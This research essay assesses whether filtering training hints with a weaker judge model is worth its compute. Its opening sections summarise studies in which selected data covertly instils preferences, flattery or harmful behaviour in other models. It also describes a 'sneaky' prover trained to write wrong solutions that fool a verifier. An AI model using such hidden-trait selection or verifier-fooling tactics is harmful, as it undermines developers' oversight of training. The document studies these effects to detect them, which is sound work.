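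The students' preferences shifted towards owls in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. In Qwen3-VL, owls made up 39.1% of answers after selection by a curator that liked owls and 28.6% after selection by a neutral one. In the other three models, the difference was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, although the underlying probabilities moved more consistently. When the question didn't list the animals, the share of owl answers did not consistently increase.

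Curators and students again came from the same checkpoint. In four further tests, the curator and student came from different checkpoints, and none met the study's criterion for transfer. Kim and colleagues also gave their curators the preference deliberately, so they did not test whether a bias a model already has would pass to another model in this way.

These results suggest a tradeoff in choosing the judge for an uplift filter. If the judge closely resembles the trained model, the same hints are more likely to help both. But a judge from the same checkpoint as the trained model also meets the condition under which these hidden preferences passed most reliably. An uplift filter uses the judge's success rate, not the likelihood it assigns to a caption, and no experiment here shows that selecting by success rate passes on a preference.

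Hidden effects can cross between different models when the selection deliberately aims at a trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select from preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. To produce a model that answers in Spanish, they calculate how much an instruction to use Spanish changes a model's probability of writing each response:

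log P(response | instruction, prompt) − log P(response | prompt)

This selection method has the same form as hint reliance, but uses an instruction instead of a hint. It scores each pair by subtracting the value for the rejected response from the value for the preferred one, then keeps the pairs with the highest scores. A model trained on the selected pairs answers in Spanish, even though none of the original data is in Spanish.

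They explain this as the sum of many weak correlations. Suppose each example pushes a model slightly towards or away from a trait, by an amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average push of 10,000 random examples will typically be within about 0.01 of zero. If a selection score correlates with the push at just 0.1, the top 10,000 of 100,000 examples will have an average push of about 0.18, though no single example would look unusual to a reader.

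The selected pairs had similar effects on models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives an example closer to weak-judge filtering, in which a model with only a billion parameters scored 740,000 preference pairs and selected 25,000 that would encourage either flattery or harmful behaviour. Training on those 25,000 pairs strengthened the intended trait compared with training on a random subset.

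Data selected with a small model can change another model's behaviour, but in both studies the researchers chose the trait and designed the score to find it. An uplift filter doesn't target a trait, so any correlation between uplift and an unrelated trait would be accidental and probably much weaker. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect their method to work less well on supervised fine-tuning data, which tend to be less varied than preference pairs. These results are a reason to test the trained model for unexpected behaviour, but they don't show that uplift filters cause it.

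### Writing for a weaker reader

A shift towards text that a weaker model can use may also be a benefit, because people may find such text easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check.

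The prover alternates between two roles, and in both it earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly. Those solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The researchers then train a new verifier on solutions from both roles, so that tricks from earlier rounds stop working, and repeat the process.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compared the prover-verifier game with training the prover only to reach correct answers. Training only for correctness produced the highest accuracy, but people found the solutions hard to check. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. After the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it wrote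 before training, but its accuracy had improved only half as much as with training for correctness alone, reaching roughly 60% rather than 80%.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. Training worked similarly when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much pretraining computation as the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

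Losing 20 points of accuracy isn't worthwhile if a program can check the answers. It may be worthwhile if a person has to find the errors, because a more accurate model could be worse to rely on if nobody notices its mistakes.

A later method may avoid most of the loss in accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model to solve problems, then another to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the answers. The solver reached 57.0% accuracy on school maths problems, and the rewritten solutions were 56.9% correct. A prover trained with their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%.

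This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The untrained model scored 9.6%, so the ordinary game achieved about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in the original study. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may also have done worse because it could not reason before writing its proof. They report that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

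An uplift filter influences the text differently from the game. Its judge uses a hint to solve a problem, whereas a verifier checks whether a finished solution is correct. The filter also only selects from hints that the author has already written, while the game repeatedly trains the prover to write differently. Hints chosen with a weak judge would plausibly be clearer to people, but the judge could also favour hints that are merely longer or more elementary.

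If a developer wants clearer text, Kim and Lee's results support using separate models for explaining and solving. The developer could use the weak judge to select data for a model that writes explanations or hints, and train the solver on data chosen for accuracy. RLAD already uses separate models for writing hints and solving problems, though for other reasons.

### Finding and correcting a shift

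A developer can look for a shift before training by labelling the hints in the pool and calculating enrichment ratios for the kept set. Useful labels include the hint's length, its topic, whether it is a recipe or a remark, whether its method is elementary or advanced, and whether it is about the format of the answer. Several of these correspond to errors that a weak judge is likely to make. Rules and a small classifier can do most of the labelling, so it should take far less compute than the rollouts.

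Restoring the original mix means discarding some hints that passed. In the recipe example, the developer would keep all 280 other hints but only 120 of the 240 recipes, which leaves 400 hints instead of 520. The original mix isn't necessarily the best one, because it reflects what the author model tends to write. Before discarding half the recipes, the developer should test both kinds of hint on the trained model, and keep all 240 if that model also gains more from recipes than from other hints.

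Labels reveal only the features that someone thought to label. To look for others, the developer could train three copies of the same model on equal numbers of tokens:

- hints that passed the filter;
- hints chosen at random from the pool;
- hints chosen at random but with the same mix of labelled features as the hints that passed.

If the first and third copies behave alike, the labelled features probably explain the filter's effect on behaviour. If they differ, something else about the selected hints matters, which could be their real usefulness or an unwanted trait. The comparison should cover the intended skill, answer length, refusals and agreement with false statements, and the developer should repeat it with several random seeds.

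Reading a sample of the kept hints takes less work but is less reliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Machine learning researchers who were shown 64 of these datasets correctly identified a behaviour the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. Side effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict, since Ye and colleagues searched for surprising ones, but a developer who wants a quick check should also ask a strong model to read the hints.

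## Whether filtering improves the trained model enough to pay for itself

The fifth premise of the argument for the filter is that the developer gains more from the better data than from any other use of the same computation.

### What the filter costs

Suppose a developer has m hints for each problem and samples n rollouts per condition. Each hint needs n rollouts, and all the hints for a problem can share one set of n rollouts without a hint. The filter therefore uses

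n × m + n = n(m + 1)

rollouts per problem. With 10,000 problems, 4 hints for each and 16 rollouts per condition, this comes to 16 × 5 × 10,000 = 800,000 rollouts. When Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, each training step used 512 rollouts, so the filter would sample as many solutions as about 1,560 of those steps.

For a hint writer that learns by supervised fine-tuning, filtering can easily take more computation than training. If each hint and its problem total 250 tokens and each rollout has 1,000, training on all 40,000 hints five times, as RLAD does with its hints, covers 50 million tokens, while the filter generates 800 million. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so with a judge as large as the trained model, the filter takes 5.3 times as much computation as training on every hint. A judge a tenth as large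 reduces this to 0.53 times, but the ratio returns to 5.3 if its rollouts run to 10,000 tokens, as those of reasoning models often do.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, give a condition for when selection reduces the total computation:

ρ < 1 − α

Here ρ is the computation used for selection divided by the computation needed to train on everything, and α is the share of the training tokens that the developer still uses. With the small judge and short rollouts, ρ is 0.53, so the filter saves computation only if it removes more than 53% of the hints. With the large judge, it can't save any. Training on a random subset also saves computation, since choosing the subset takes almost none, so the filter must produce a better model than random selection does.

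### A cheap judge or fewer trials of the trained model

If a rollout by the judge takes a tenth as much compute as one by the trained model, the developer could replace the judge's 800,000 rollouts with 80,000 by the trained model, an average of only 1.6 per condition. The trained model's rollouts would measure the right quantity with a lot of noise, while the judge's would measure a slightly different quantity more precisely.

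Suppose true uplifts have a standard deviation of s = 10 points for both models, and both succeed about half the time. The standard error e is 17.7 points for the judge and 55.9 for the trained model. Measured uplift correlates with the same model's true uplift at

s / √(s² + e²)

which is 0.49 for the judge and 0.18 for the trained model. The judge's figure still has to be multiplied by r, the correlation between the two models' true uplifts. The judge is therefore the better choice if r is above 0.18 / 0.49, or about 0.36. The next table repeats the calculation for larger budgets.

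| Judge's rollouts per condition | Trained model's rollouts for the same price | Agreement r that the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 0.45 |
| 160 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 640 | 64 | 0.78 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 0.89 |

A weaker judge is most competitive when the developer's budget allows few rollouts. A larger budget reduces the noise in both models' estimates but not the disagreement between the models. At the smallest budget, keeping the half of the hints that a judge with r = 0.6 rates highest raises their average true uplift by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 points when the trained model selects them using 1.6 rollouts.

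The developer could also have the trained model test hints for only 1,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per condition. A developer who needs 2,000 hints would have to keep half of the 4,000 tested by the trained model, but could keep just the best 5% of 40,000 using the judge. The judge's selection is then better if r is above 0.39, and it can cover more problems.

These thresholds make the judge look somewhat better than it is, because its errors can systematically favour easy problems or elementary hints, while the trained model's errors are mostly random. A developer would also have to estimate r before relying on the table.

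### When costly selection has paid

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) compared selection methods under a compute budget that covers both selection and training. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method that uses the least compute selects training examples that share words with the target task, and another compares texts using a small embedding model. A perplexity method runs a language model over every example once. A gradient method called LESS takes about three times as much compute as the perplexity method, roughly as much as training on every example once.

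When Yin and Rush fixed only the amount of training, LESS gave the best results. When they also counted the compute used for selection, the two methods that needed the least compute did best for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The more compute-intensive methods did better only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity-based selection to justify its compute, and about 10 times as large for gradient-based selection. A later survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), repeats these ratios and recommends simple rules or even random sampling for small budgets.

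An uplift filter takes much more computation than a filter based on perplexity or gradients. In the example with 250-token hints, the judge generates 20,000 tokens for each hint, which takes about as much computation as running it over the hint and its problem 80 times. The ratios of 5 and 10 don't carry over directly, because uplift might be a better guide to useful data than perplexity or gradients. But it would have to be much better to justify the extra computation.

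Compute-heavy selection is easier to justify when its results are reused. When Yin and Rush used a 7-billion-parameter model for selection and divided the compute used by LESS across several target tasks, the method matched the best alternatives at 10 tasks and beat them at 20. A developer could similarly use one set of filtered hints to train several models, provided the hints suit all of them.

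Luo and colleagues describe other cases in which researchers counted the compute used to select data. RDS+, a method for choosing instruction data, was more compute-efficient than random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. D4, which removes near-duplicate documents from pretraining data, saved about 4,300 GPU hours of training but took 888 GPU hours to run. They also point out that the best data can depend on the budget, so weighing the filter's compute against the value of a fixed subset doesn't determine which subset the developer should have chosen.

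### Results of RLAD and MagicBeanStalk

On AIME 2025, RLAD's solver scored 42.45% with hints, while ordinary reinforcement learning without hints scored 37.92%. That is a relative gain of 12%, although the paper's introduction gives an average improvement of 44%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so RLAD's lead is about 1.4 problems. On AIME 2024, RLAD led by 7.3 points, partly because ordinary reinforcement learning scored 4.4 points below the untrained model. On HMMT 2025, another competition, RLAD led by only 0.6 points.

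Qu and colleagues also trained three versions of RLAD without its ordering of problems from easy to hard, leaving the filter unchanged. With hints, these scored between 36.5% and 37.5% on AIME 2025, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning without hints. Removing only the ordering lowered RLAD's score by 5.0 points, more than its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning.

The experiments on MagicBeanStalk have better controls. Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b for one epoch on 2,195 seed problems, on a similar number of new problems that a strong model wrote directly from those seeds, or on a similar number from MagicBeanStalk. The best average scores on four competition benchmarks were 65.3% with the seeds, 63.9% with direct synthesis and 69.2% with MagicBeanStalk. This is good evidence for the whole pipeline, but the experiment did not include a version without the effectivity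 test.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens during training, then tested the model on eight benchmarks at several response-length limits. The "filtered source problems" in the table are existing problems that the model sometimes solved and could finish within the training limit.

| Training data | Tested at 16K tokens | 24K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
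| None (starting model) | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Filtered source problems | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Direct synthesis | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

With a 16,000-token limit, filtering the source problems by difficulty, without adding new ones, produced 70% of MagicBeanStalk's gain. At 32,000 tokens, MagicBeanStalk's gain shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, and the model trained on filtered source problems did worse than the starting model. Much of the improvement at the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it. MagicBeanStalk seems to have improved the model's mathematics too, because it raised accuracy on 47 especially hard problems from 16.2% to 27.1% at 32,000 tokens.

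Lu and colleagues also applied the method to finance, turning 340 expert questions into about 14,200 training problems. Training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.4% to 39.3% on one benchmark and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another. They did not train that model on other finance data for comparison.

Filtering by difficulty can clearly pay for itself. Lu and colleagues took 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulty as their whole collection, and picked out the 862 that gpt-oss-120b solved in some of its eight attempts but not all. One epoch on the 862 gave a higher average accuracy than one epoch on all 6,922. With 16 rollouts per problem in training, the costs are roughly:

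- **Filtered:** 6,922 × 8 rollouts to find the problems, plus 862 × 16 to train on them, or about 69,000.
- **Unfiltered:** 6,922 × 16 rollouts to train on everything, or about 111,000.

The filter's rollouts had a longer token limit, so the saving may be smaller. The filter only had to find problems that gave a training signal, in a collection where about 88% gave none. The trained model attempted the problems itself, without hints or a weaker judge.

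Building new problems takes far more tokens. In the comparison on 64 seeds, MagicBeanStalk used an estimated 14.3 million tokens and direct synthesis 16.0 million. MagicBeanStalk used about 0.5 million tokens for each seed that yielded a new problem with suitable difficulty and the right reasoning, compared with 1.2 million for direct synthesis. If difficulty is the only criterion, both methods used about 0.3 million tokens per successful seed.

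### How much there is to gain from cleaner data

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from filtering solutions to maths problems. A strong model wrote 128,000 solutions with correct final answers, some reached by faulty reasoning. The researchers tried four filters that removed 6–12% of the solutions, two based on a model's verdict and two on quality scores. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% after training on the unfiltered data and between 43.0% and 43.8% after training on the filtered sets.

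In a small sample of the solutions the filters flagged, only about 60% were faulty, so Toshniwal and colleagues also added bad solutions on purpose. With at least 256,000 examples, making 20% of them wrong did little or no harm.

Other choices affected the score much more. Training on the strong author's solutions gave a score of 37.9%, compared with 30.1% for the small model's own solutions, with the same problems and the same number of solutions for each. Increasing the number of different problems from 1,000 to 6,500, with the total number of examples fixed, raised the score by 10.5 points. An uplift filter can reduce the variety of problems by rejecting every hint for those that the judge always or never solves, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of better hints.

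The tolerance for bad data has limits, though. In the invented pool of 200 helpful and 800 useless hints, two-thirds of the hints that pass a 16-rollout filter are useless, far more than 20%. Useless hints may also harm a hint writer more than a solver, because they are direct examples of what the hint writer should write.

*Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can hurt as well as help. Its method, FROST, scores each synthetic example during training by how well its gradient agrees with a running average of gradients from real examples. If a batch's average score is moderate compared with recent batches, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it drops the lowest-scoring quarter and any examples with extremely high scores.

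The researchers tested FROST on a small model that translates questions into database queries. All the versions in the table also trained on the same real data.

| Treatment of the synthetic data | Share dropped | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| FROST | 20.4% | 65.7% |
| Keep everything | 0% | 64.8% |
| Drop examples at random | 20.4% | 64.1% |
| Filter examples in every batch | 32.2% | 63.1% |
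| Drop every batch outside the moderate range | 80.0% | 60.7% |
| Use none of it | 100% | 57.1% |

Each half of the method did worse on its own than no filter. This may be partly because both versions dropped more data than FROST, but losing useful examples to remove bad ones is a real drawback. Higher-scoring data was also not always better. In an image classification experiment, a model trained on the highest-scoring batches was 2.7 points less accurate after 30 steps than one trained on batches with moderate scores.

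Filtering helped more when the synthetic data was harmful. In an advertising system, the synthetic examples involved guesses about which advert had led to a purchase, and adding all of them made prediction error 0.211% higher than training on real data alone. Filtering with FROST made the error 0.096% lower than that baseline. Dropping 70% of the examples at random still left it 0.023% higher, so the improvement did not come just from using less synthetic data.

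FROST also adds little computation, because it uses gradients from training the developer is already doing. It reduced training speed by 6.8% for image classification and 5.7% for advertising. But unlike an uplift filter, it needs real examples of the target task.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has compared an uplift filter with its alternatives using the same total compute. A developer could do so by taking 10,000 problems with four hints each and choosing one hint per problem in four different ways. This gives four training sets of equal size that cover the same problems. The compute figures below are invented but realistic. The unit is one rollout by the trained model, and the total budget is 250,000 units. A judge rollout uses a tenth of a unit, as does checking whether a hint is correct.

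| Choice of hint for each problem | Cost of selection | Left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 250,000 |
| Random, from hints that a model confirms are correct | 4,000 | 246,000 |
| Highest uplift for a weak judge, 20 rollouts per condition | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Highest uplift for the trained model, 2 rollouts per condition | 100,000 | 150,000 |

The developer should first give all four sets the same amount of training to see which hints are better. In a second comparison, each version should use the rest of its budget. Luo and colleagues recommend stating how the remainder is used, since new data, repeated passes and longer training differ in value. In a system like RLAD, it could go to more reinforcement learning of the hint writer, which also uses solver rollouts. The final tests should use problems that were not used for selection or tuning, with the same token limit for every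 version.

Each version also needs several training runs because scores vary from run to run. A standard deviation of 0.8 points is within the range that Toshniwal and colleagues report. With that much variation and four runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a true advantage of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. With eight runs each, the standard error falls to 0.4.

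Choosing one hint per problem keeps every problem, whereas a real filter can drop some entirely. A further comparison could let each method choose any 10,000 of the 40,000 hints, to test whether the loss of variety matters.

If the weak judge's hints produce a better model with equal training but a worse one with equal total compute, the filter works but is worth using only for data that will train several models. If hints that only passed the correctness check work just as well, the developer can skip the rollouts. If filtering with two rollouts by the trained model works better than filtering with twenty by the judge, the judge's disagreement with the trained model does more harm than noise does, and more judge rollouts won't fix it.
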